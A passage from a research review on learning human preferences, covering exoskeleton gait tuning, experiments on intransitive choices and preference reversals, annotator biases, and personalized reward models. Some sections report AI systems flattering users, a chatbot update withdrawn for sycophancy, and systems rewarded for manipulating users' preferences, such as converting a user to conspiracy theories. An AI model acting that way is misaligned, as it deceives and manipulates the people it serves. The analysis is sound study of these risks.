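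Four people preferred the learned gait in all four of their comparisons, one preferred it in three, and one preferred it in only one. That makes 20 of 24 comparisons, and random answers would favor the learned gait at least 20 times in about one of every 1,300 trials. But four comparisons are weak evidence about any one person, because someone with no preference would choose the learned gait all four times in one trial out of 16.

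Beating a random gait is also a weak test of the learning method. If someone tried 30 random gaits and could reliably identify the best, they would prefer it to a new random gait about 97% of the time. People can't remember 30 gaits that well, but the trial still needed a comparison with a simpler procedure like this. A standard gait designed for comfort might also have beaten the random ones. Without either comparison, we can't tell how much the learning method added.

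The preferred step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, almost the full range available. Errors in the estimates may explain some of this spread, but people also seemed to differ in what they preferred. A measure that favours keeping the body's weight over the supporting foot predicted all of one person's preferences, while a measure that favours a more dynamic walk predicted only 12.5% of them. The second measure predicted all of the preferences of two other people. Tucker and colleagues conclude that no single measure is likely to describe everyone's preferences.

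### Adding ratings to comparisons and suggestions

POLAR, the toolbox for tuning robots, combines CoSpar, LineCoSpar and a third method that maps a person's preferences more broadly. This mapping requires trying a wider range of gaits, some of which may be unpleasant. Comparisons alone can't show whether a gait is acceptable, so POLAR also lets people rate each gait using ordered categories. It uses these ratings to avoid gaits the person would probably dislike.

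Tucker and colleagues recommend treating comparisons as the most reliable kind of feedback, followed by suggestions and then ratings. In POLAR's simulations, each additional kind of feedback improved learning, whether the aim was to find the best option or to map the whole utility function. The researchers ran 50 simulations for each combination.

These simulations compare the methods after the same number of trials. This makes sense if walking takes most of the time, since a rating adds only a few seconds to a walk. It makes less sense for email drafts, where a person might answer another comparison in the time it takes to rate a draft. The POLAR paper describes earlier uses of the methods on exoskeletons, a prosthesis and walking robots, but doesn't include a new trial of how people respond to the different kinds of feedback.

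### Comparisons against demonstrations

Merker and colleagues compared the effort of answering comparisons with that of demonstrating a movement by guiding a robot arm. Twelve people watched simulated movements of a robot carrying coffee and chose between them, with an explanation of what to pay attention to. A different group of 12, from an earlier study, had moved the arm themselves. Both groups filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which higher scores mean a heavier workload:

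| Measure | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant, which is expected because watching a screen takes less physical effort than moving a robot arm. The study found no clear difference in how much thought the two methods took, but with 12 people per group, it could easily have missed one. The two groups also came from separate studies, so the people or procedures may have differed in other ways. These results cover workload rather than accuracy.

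Besides making the learned reward more accurate, explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. But participants didn't rank the versions with explanations significantly higher, and some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several. Focusing on one feature may also affect what the robot learns. In simulations where only one feature was unclear, accuracy with explanations peaked after a few questions and then fell, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

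Merker and colleagues told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person, instead of having them express their own tastes. Assigning these goals let the researchers measure how well the robot learned them, but someone following instructions may answer more consistently than someone working out what they like.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) notes that corrections can be hard to interpret when the robot's model can't represent what the person wants. Corrections can also be awkward to make, as they were for people dragging markers in PR2's simulator, so the result may not be quite what the person intended.

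### When ratings and comparisons disagree

*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) collected both ratings and direct comparisons from nine healthy adults. Three used only an ankle exoskeleton, three used only an elbow exoskeleton, and three used both. If someone rates one gait higher than another but then chooses the other in a direct comparison, at least one answer must be wrong or the person must have changed their mind. Counting such conflicts would help researchers decide how much to trust each kind of feedback.

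Participants rated each setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable and compared it with the previous one. If they preferred the setting they had rated lower, the researchers asked them to answer both questions again until the conflict disappeared. The analysis used only the final answers. This procedure makes the data easier to model, but it removes evidence of how often ratings and comparisons disagree. Participants may also have changed an honest answer just to be consistent.

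A score on the screen can also affect people's choices. In a trial described in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose between clips of robots, with each clip's total reward shown above it. The researchers intended the numbers to help only when the choice was unclear. In some pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect, so they weren't simply following the score. But when they chose the clip with the higher reward, we can't tell whether they liked it better or were following the number.

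### Whether a learned preference lasts

A gait that feels best after an hour may not feel best after a month. The blind rankings for CoSpar and the validation for LineCoSpar came right after the learning phase, so they tested whether the model had captured the wearer's preferences that day. LineCoSpar's participants were also new to exoskeletons and may still have been learning to walk in one. In the 12-comparison trial in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, participants first had ten minutes to get used to the device, which helps but may not be long enough for their preferences to settle.

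Preferences can also depend on what the person is doing. In Baek and colleagues' study, six people each tried 101 kinds of ankle assistance at each of three walking speeds. On average, they preferred stronger assistance, and earlier in the step, as they walked faster. For all six, preferences were generally more alike at similar speeds than at very different ones. A setting learned at one speed may therefore be a poor choice at another.

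In the elbow study, people lifted weights before and after up to 30 unassisted curls. They tended to prefer stronger and earlier assistance after the curls, which suggests that fatigue affects preferences. But the researchers always tested the conditions without prior exercise first, so that fatigue wouldn't carry over into them. The change could also come from having used the device for longer.

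Learning a wearer's preferences from scratch in each situation would take a lot of walking. Data from other people could reduce this, but Liu and colleagues note that it is burdensome to collect, so their method learns only from the current wearer. Baek and colleagues instead reuse the same person's answers from similar situations. Their model adds speed or load as an input to the Gaussian process, so an answer at one speed affects estimates for nearby speeds more than for distant ones.

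They tested this by giving the model only part of each person's data and comparing its estimates with those from the full data. With five settings per speed, the average correlation for the ankle device was 0.72, compared with 0.64 when the model learned each speed separately. Separate learning would have needed about eight settings to do as well. The benefit for the elbow device was smaller and disappeared once the model had about 16 settings per condition. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between situations, sharing answers made the estimates worse.

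All of this analysis was done after the participants had finished, so the model was not used to choose the settings they tried. For that reason, Baek and colleagues say that its benefit to people using an exoskeleton has not yet been shown.

Researchers would need to repeat the same comparisons both within the first session and on another day to find out whether preferences last. Suppose someone gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again within the hour. The same rate a month later would give no sign that their preferences had changed, but if it fell to 65%, some of the drop would probably reflect a change in what they like, and the system would need to keep asking.

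## Experiments and arguments on whether choices reveal values

Someone who gives the same answer every time a question is repeated may still have no stable utility function. Their answers to different pairs may contradict each other, or their answers may change when the question is asked differently. Psychologists have looked for both problems since at least the 1960s, mostly with small gambles, whose features they can set exactly.

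### Choices that go in circles

A person's choices between pairs of options can form a cycle even if each choice is sensible. Suppose someone prefers shorter emails, but when two drafts differ by 20 words or less, they ignore length and pick the warmer one. Three drafts have 100, 115 and 130 words, and each longer draft is warmer. The person picks the 115-word draft over the 100-word one, and the 130-word draft over the 115-word one, because the longer draft is warmer each time. But the 130-word draft is 30 words longer than the 100-word one, so between those two they pick the shorter. No utility function can reproduce all three choices.

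Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to bring out this pattern:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose gamble e over gamble a because e's chance of winning was clearly better. After a short test of 18 Harvard undergraduates, he kept the eight whose choices tended to follow this pattern. They compared every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their answers.

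For six of the eight students, the majority choices formed a cycle. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with different scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Among the 15 students Tversky had selected for the main test, 31% of triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected from noisy but transitive choices. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive. When shown the record, one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but then agreed that the rule behind the cycle was a reasonable way to choose.

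Tversky also proved that the linear form of utility is hard to relax for people who compare options one feature at a time. Suppose they turn the difference on each feature into an advantage for one option and add up the advantages. With three or more features, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference. Anyone who ignores small differences, or gives large ones extra weight, can end up choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

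However, someone's average choices can form a cycle even if their preferences were never circular at any one time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a professor who teaches in a different building each day and always holds meetings at the nearest of three places. Over many weeks, the professor picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. But on any given day, the professor ranks the three places consistently by distance.

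Choices that come from a changing mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for any three options. The professor's choices add up to exactly 1, so they pass. An email user who picked D over C, C over B and B over D 70% of the time each would score 1.1 and fail.

Six of Tversky's eight students broke this rule, but only one broke it by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened, using updated prizes and two new sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices. One student failed the test significantly on both sets with cash prizes, and nobody failed it on the set with prizes such as film rentals. The test was fairly sensitive, detecting 77% of the violations the researchers generated at random. The argument continues, and *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard,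 Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares rival explanations of intransitive choices.

So there is little evidence for truly circular preferences. But the mixture that explains Tversky's data lets a person's ranking change from one answer to the next, whereas the methods in the earlier sections usually fit one utility function to all the answers. For the professor, the best fit would be a three-way tie, which doesn't match the professor's ranking on any day. A system could predict the choices perfectly if it included the day in the context, but someone would first have to realise that the day mattered.

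### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on another

The way a question is asked can affect people's answers more than noise does. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately.

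If both answers came from the same utility function, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. Often they did the opposite:

| Experiment | People | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, no real bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, no real bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

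The percentages are shares of the occasions on which people chose that bet. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people contradicted themselves every time they chose the safe bet. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the contradictions, because they were mostly in one direction and people reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed those preferences. In the third experiment, participants answered each question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final one.

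Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize matters less. The second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs, a relatively bigger prize on the long shot led more people to price it higher (a correlation of 0.55) but had no effect on how many chose it (−0.03). Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same kind of reversal among customers of a Las Vegas casino, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

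People don't necessarily see a problem when their choices conflict with the prices they set. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of an interview, a student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times, yet priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at between 500 and 650. When asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) notes that such results imply either intransitive preferences or preferences that depend on the method of asking. The second possibility is a problem for systems that combine comparisons with ratings, as POLAR does for exoskeletons, because they treat both as noisy evidence about one utility function. If people weigh the features differently in each task, the estimate will depend on the mix of questions, and collecting more answers in the same mix won't remove that dependence.

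We also can't assume that the method with more consistent answers is more reliable. In the first experiment, 70% of people never priced a safe bet above the bet it was paired with, while most people's choices varied from pair to pair. The prices may only have been more consistent because people started from the same point every time.

### Preferences that form during the questions

These results led many psychologists to conclude that people often work out a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already hold. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. The wording and order of survey questions also change the answers, as do hunger and other physical states.

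Answering can also change the preference. After choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when they had no firm preference beforehand. Some of this effect can appear without any real change, because a choice also provides information about the person that an earlier, noisy rating missed. But if part of the effect is real, it complicates the usual way of checking a learned preference, which is to repeat the question. A user who is undecided between drafts C and D might happen to pick D, like it more as a result, and pick it again when the question is repeated. The model would then appear to have found a preference that existed before the first question.

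### Judging what an AI system wrote

People who compare AI outputs face similar difficulties. In the PRISM-X study of chatbots, nearly a third of people had a different favourite when they rated than when they ranked, so the result depended on whether a system used the ratings or the rankings.

Paid annotators may also answer a different question from the one a developer intends. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would train an AI system and wanted it to learn a particular norm. Other annotators applied the same written principles differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that such judgements are more like survey answers than observations of a stable preference.

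Participants in PRISM-X gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users. The correlation in PRISM-X doesn't show that people liked the flattery itself, since the flattering conversations may have differed in other ways. Length and confidence raise the same problem. For example, a longer answer often contains more useful information, so people who choose it could be choosing the length or the information. An experimenter could separate these effects by asking people to compare an answer with a padded version of itself, or with a version that makes the same claims but sounds more certain.

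The effect of order is easier to measure and correct. If someone shown two identical drafts picks the first one 60% of the time, then coming first is worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 units of utility, in the Bradley–Terry model. The gap between D and C is only 0.6, so D would win 73% of the time when shown first and 55% when shown second. Showing each draft first half the time brings the average to 64%, close to the 65% expected with no order effect. Randomizing the order doesn't correct for length, because a padded draft is long in either position.

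### Whether edits depend on the draft

If people set prices by adjusting from a starting point, they may edit in the same way. Suppose a user's ideal email has 80 words, but they make only 60% of the change needed to reach that length. They would cut a 200-word draft to 128 words and extend a 40-word draft to 64. A system that treated both results as ideal would infer two contradictory ideal lengths.

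Coactive learning can cope with this kind of anchoring because both edits move the length in the right direction. If utility falls with the square of the distance from 80 words, each edit closes 84% of the utility gap, so α in the regret bounds is 0.84 and there are no errors.

A draft that changes what the user wants is a bigger problem. Someone who would have written a casual reply might see a formal draft, decide that the occasion calls for formality, and keep the tone. The system would then count its own suggestion as evidence of the user's taste. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people one of two drafts for the same writing task, then some days later ask them to choose between finished versions of both. If people had only stopped editing too early, both groups should make similar choices. If each group preferred the version based on its own draft, the draft had probably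 shaped the preference.

### What people compare when behaviour unfolds over time

Even when someone's values are known, it may be unclear what they are comparing when they choose. Christiano and colleagues' method for learning from video clips assumes that people prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider the situations at the start and end of each clip. In one clip they describe, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In another, a car that is about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the driving in the second.

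They propose that people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call the clip's regret. When actions have predictable results, this is

V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward that anyone could still earn from that point. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts with a V of 0 and ends with a V of −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts at −5, since a scrape is the best it can hope for, and ends at 0 after paying 5. Its regret is zero.

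To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs along the way. They then collected 1,812 preferences between clips from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.69 for guessing, which means they typically gave people's actual answers probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret described people's choices better than total reward did, but left much about them unexplained.

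The choice between the two models can still have large consequences. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. If we add 2 points to every step, the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length stays the same, so a learner that assumes people compare totals can't tell the two reward functions apart. But the robot now earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a related error, in which a learner takes a measure of how good each action is relative to the best one and treats it as reward.

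Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people can switch between comparing clips by total reward and comparing them by regret. They taught everyone the same reward, then displayed either the total reward or the regret of each clip. People's choices moved towards whichever number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the numbers also moved their choices towards it, but in a new game only the training on total reward still had an effect. Changing only the wording of the question sometimes had an effect.

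The researchers recommend these methods to make people's answers fit the model that will learn from them. That works if the designer knows which model is in use. Otherwise, two groups with the same values could give different answers because their screens showed them different things, and the system would infer that they wanted different things. Most language model training compares single responses, where the distinction largely disappears, but it would matter for comparing long conversations or the work of AI agents.

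### The case for preferences as a target

There are still good reasons for a system to follow people's choices. If a wearer says that one gait is more comfortable, an engineer who overrules them has to claim to know more about their comfort than they do. Following people's preferences respects their judgement about their own lives. It also doesn't require a theory of what makes a life go well, so people who disagree about that can use the same method. An email assistant can learn that someone likes short messages without its designers having to decide whether short messages are better.

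A model learned from preferences also makes predictions that people can contradict. A wearer who tries the learned gait and dislikes it shows that the model is wrong, whereas a designer could hold on to a theory of comfort despite any number of complaints.

Much of this case holds despite the experiments. Tversky, and Lichtenstein and Slovic, chose gambles they expected to produce inconsistent preferences, while most people in the LineCoSpar trial preferred the gait the algorithm had learned for them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the approach but accept that a single reward function can be appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. They object to using it as the target for an assistant that helps someone with everything over many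 years.

### What a preference leaves out

One objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that a preference doesn't include the reasons for it. Suppose two people always choose the shorter email, one because their colleagues are busy and the other because they dislike small talk. They would give the same answers about work emails, so the same weights would fit both. But when a colleague's parent dies, the first might want to write a long letter and the second might not. To predict that, a system has to know why each person chose the shorter emails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling how people evaluate an option on each of their values, how they weigh those evaluations in a particular context, and how they then decide.

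They also doubt that people can always weigh their values against each other. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at risk of poverty and moving to a rich country with no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus for moving should make the person prefer to move, and for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. An experiment that forces people to choose hides the problem, because it records a choice even when they prefer neither option.

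Separating values from mistakes in a person's choices also requires some assumption about the mistakes. In the noisy-choice formula, the probability of choosing an option depends on kU, so reversing the signs of both k and U leaves the probabilities unchanged. The same data therefore fit both a person who usually picks what they like and a person with the opposite tastes who usually picks what they hate. The second explanation is implausible, but the data alone can't rule it out.

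Some preferences are poor guides even when the system learns them correctly. People may want to hurt someone, or may have come to accept bad conditions because they had no alternative.

### Raising satisfaction by changing the person

The methods so far treat the person's utility function as something to discover. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants usually target a user's current preferences and don't allow for change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the system itself can change those preferences.

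Suppose that the email user who dislikes formality would come to like it after receiving ten formal emails, so that its weight would go from −0.6 to +0.6. An assistant writes 100 emails and can follow one of two plans:

| Plan | First 10 emails | Next 90 emails | Total satisfaction | Total by the original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always send D | 0.8 each | 0.8 each | 80 | 80 |
| Always send C | 0.2 each | 1.4 each | 128 | 20 |

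An assistant that maximizes the satisfaction the user feels at the time will send C and change the user. By the user's original standards, this is by far the worse plan. Comparisons alone can't put the old and new user's satisfaction on a common scale. A company that counts ratings or clicks can still add them up, but the sum may not be meaningful.

In a more troubling example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he would initially score at −100 but would score at +100 once he believed them. Over ten steps, converting Bob earns −100 once and +100 nine times, for a total of 800, while his original preferences would put the total at −1,000. Converting him is the best policy whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead. This system would be rewarded for changing what a user approves of, whereas the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained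 learned to find users who would already approve of harmful advice.

Using the person's original preferences throughout would protect Bob, but only if he started using the system before he believed the conspiracy theories. If he started afterwards, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and could prevent him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. Her original preference looks wiser, but following it forever would let one past decision overrule everything she learns afterwards.

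They compared eight possible objectives for such cases. Each either gave the system a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. This is partly because the same numbers can describe both good and bad influence. If Bob's scores were for exercise, which he disliked at first and later enjoyed, many people would call the system's influence helpful. To tell the cases apart, we need to know what changed and how.

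### What the replies can answer

A better model of error can account for some of the evidence from gambles. A mixture of rankings can explain most of Tversky's cycles. A model with a separate effect for each kind of question could describe the gap between prices and choices, but it wouldn't determine which of the two the system should act on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. This assumption rules out a person who always picks what they hate, and it gives more weight to decisions that someone has thought about for longer. It doesn't address preferences that change or that harm other people.

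Another reply is to aim for what people would want if they knew more and had time to reflect. This deals with mistaken beliefs, such as when a user is satisfied because they think a booking was made when it wasn't. It also covers changes that come from learning, because the system can treat the later preference as better informed. It doesn't cover changes of taste or commitment, where neither the earlier nor the later self has made a mistake. Also, nobody can observe what a perfectly informed person would choose, so the user can no longer prove the model wrong just by disagreeing with it.

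Partial orderings address the choices that people can't settle. Suppose an assistant gives brevity a weight of 0.8 but allows formality any weight between −0.6 and +0.6, because the user feels torn about it. Drafts C and D each beat both A and B at any weight in that range, but C beats D only if the weight is positive. The assistant can discard A and B, the two long drafts, and let the user choose between C and D. But this means it can't always act alone, and a user who wanted it to pick one will find it less helpful. A partial ordering also doesn't stop the system from changing the person until the ordering is complete.

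Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to base limits on the system's role. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant and use the person's preferences as information about how to help. A good assistant admits when it is unsure, leaves hard choices to the person, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to help them hurt others. This standard would forbid converting Bob, even though converting him raises his satisfaction. They add that annotators already judge whether responses are helpful or harmless, so much of what developers call learning preferences is learning a standard of this kind.

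This reply covers the most objections, but accepting it means giving up part of the original case for preferences. Someone has to decide what counts as manipulation, and that requires at least a partial theory of what is good for people. Kanwal and Tran propose, among other conditions, that people should endorse the changes on reflection, but the converted Bob might sincerely endorse his. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate its standards, which moves the decision from the individual user to a group. Within the limits the group sets, the assistant can still learn from each user's choices and edits whether to send C or D.

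## Preference data from many people: how much individuals differ

Learning each user's preferences separately is only worthwhile if users want different things. Many preference datasets can't show whether they do, because they don't record who made each judgement. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, attached an anonymous ID to every rating. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did the same on a larger scale with a dataset called Community Alignment. HH-RLHF, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has no such IDs:

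| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person described their values and then held six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message, and the person scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two replies to each later message.

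Zhang and colleagues hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the best of four replies, based on their own opinions. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can compare their choices. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks, such as having to pick out the only relevant reply in a set. The instructions were in English, so the dataset leaves out people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese, for example.

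### Disagreement and noise

In PRISM, even the model most popular with a representative sample of Americans was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others; chance would give 25%. Some of this disagreement may not come from differences in people's preferences, because people asked about different things and the same person might not choose the same model twice.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey in which everyone chose from the same replies. They asked 3,000 people in each of the five countries about everyday requests, such as a wedding toast. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, each with an ordinary reply from the language model Llama 3.3 and three others that expressed different values. On one scale, always choosing traditional replies gave a score of 0 and always choosing secular ones gave a score of 1. Scores varied widely within each country, but their distributions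 were similar across the five countries.

Some of that spread must be noise. The main analysis excludes choices of the ordinary reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so a typical American's score is based on only about three choices. Even if everyone had picked at random among the other replies, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.25.

Asking people the same question twice would help separate noise from real differences. Suppose everyone is equally consistent, repeating their own choice between two replies 80% of the time, while two different people agree 60% of the time. If everyone had the same favourite, two people would also agree 80% of the time, so some people must have different favourites. Repeating a choice 80% of the time means picking the favourite 89% of the time, so two people with opposite favourites would agree only 20% of the time. The overall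 rate of 60% then means that two-thirds of pairs share a favourite, which happens if 21% of people prefer the less popular reply.

### What a pooled model learns

The email user from earlier sections puts a weight of 0.8 on brevity and −0.6 on formality. Suppose a second person has exactly the opposite weights, −0.8 and 0.6, and both answer the same number of questions about the four drafts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their choices would be:

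| Choice | First person | Second person | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over C | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| D over B | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| D over A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| C over B | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| C over A | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| B over A | 65% | 35% | 50% |

The pooled answers look as if people chose at random, so a model fitted to them learns weights of zero, and more data won't help. If the system knew who gave each answer, it could learn each person's weights and predict 67% of the choices correctly. No model could do better, because neither person is fully consistent.

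If the first person supplies three-quarters of the answers, D beats C 57% of the time in the pooled data. The model then ranks the drafts as the first person does and sends everyone D, the second person's least favourite.

### Borda count and minorities

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to many people's pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. Here, an option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other options, across everyone who might be asked. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally many comparisons for every pair and a separate score for each option.

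This is because fitting continues until each option's predicted wins match its actual wins. When options face the same opponents, an option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking options by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

For example, suppose 60% of users have the first person's weights, and the other 40% put −0.4 on brevity and 0.6 on formality. Nobody makes mistakes:

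| Draft | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.12 | 40% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 67% |
| D | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.32 | 60% |

The pooled model puts C first, though it is nobody's favourite. Most users prefer D to C, and D also has the higher average utility. For every pair of drafts, the majority prefers the one with the higher average utility, yet the model gets the order wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist. The majority could get the model to put D first by falsely reporting that they prefer B to C.

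The minority benefits in this example because C suits them better than D, but a minority can also lose badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns whether to mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users don't need the grant and lose 0.1 in utility when the chatbot mentions it, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.92, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

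If the low-income students gained only 0.1, leaving it out would give the higher average utility, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons alone.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in PRISM when they simulated choosing one language model for all Americans. Using the ratings of 100 white participants served the population as a whole at least as well as using those of a representative sample of 100, but it left non-white participants worse off.

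One partial remedy is to learn a range of scores for each response and avoid those that some people might rate very badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested it on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A wide range can come from different people, different instructions or one inconsistent person, and the method doesn't distinguish between them.

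### How personalized models share information

One person can give enough answers to fit two weights, but not enough to train a reward model for text. Personalized reward models therefore learn most of their parameters from all users' data and only a small part from each user's.

The most direct way is to learn a few reward dimensions that everyone shares and give each person their own weights on them. This is the email model, except that the program also learns the features.

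Another way is to infer a vector of numbers that describes the user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, turn each of a person's comparisons into an estimate μ_i with variance σ_i². They combine the estimates by

μ_u = Σ(μ_i/σ_i²) / Σ(1/σ_i²), with variance σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1/σ_i²),

so more certain estimates count for more. The person's weights then depend on how close this result is to several preference types that all users share. A new user needs no further training. However, the formula doesn't register contradictions. Estimates of +1 and −1, each with a variance of 1, combine to 0 with a variance of 0.5, the same variance as two estimates of +1.

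A system can also put the person's past comparisons into the reward model's prompt, or first summarise them in a written profile. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models' predictions depend on which responses the person chose. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so that the prompt described someone with the opposite tastes, but 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Including past comparisons still raised accuracy in training, so the models may have relied on other clues, such as the topics of a person's earlier questions.

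Wang and colleagues instead change some of the model's weights after each comparison, in proportion to the difference between its internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. Their method closely resembles the preference perceptron and improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods.

Some methods need no comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) generates many drafts and trains a small model to pick the one closest in wording to what the person wrote. This treats the person's own text as an optimal example.

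### Learning a good starting point

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, combine shared reward dimensions with a starting point that the program learns from many users. They call the method Meta Reward Modeling. The reward for user i is

r_i(x, y) = w_{i,1}φ_1(x, y) + … + w_{i,K}φ_K(x, y),

where the functions φ_k are the same for everyone and the weights w_i belong to the user. Training repeats these steps:

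1. Take a small group of users and split each person's comparisons, using 10% for learning and 90% for checking.
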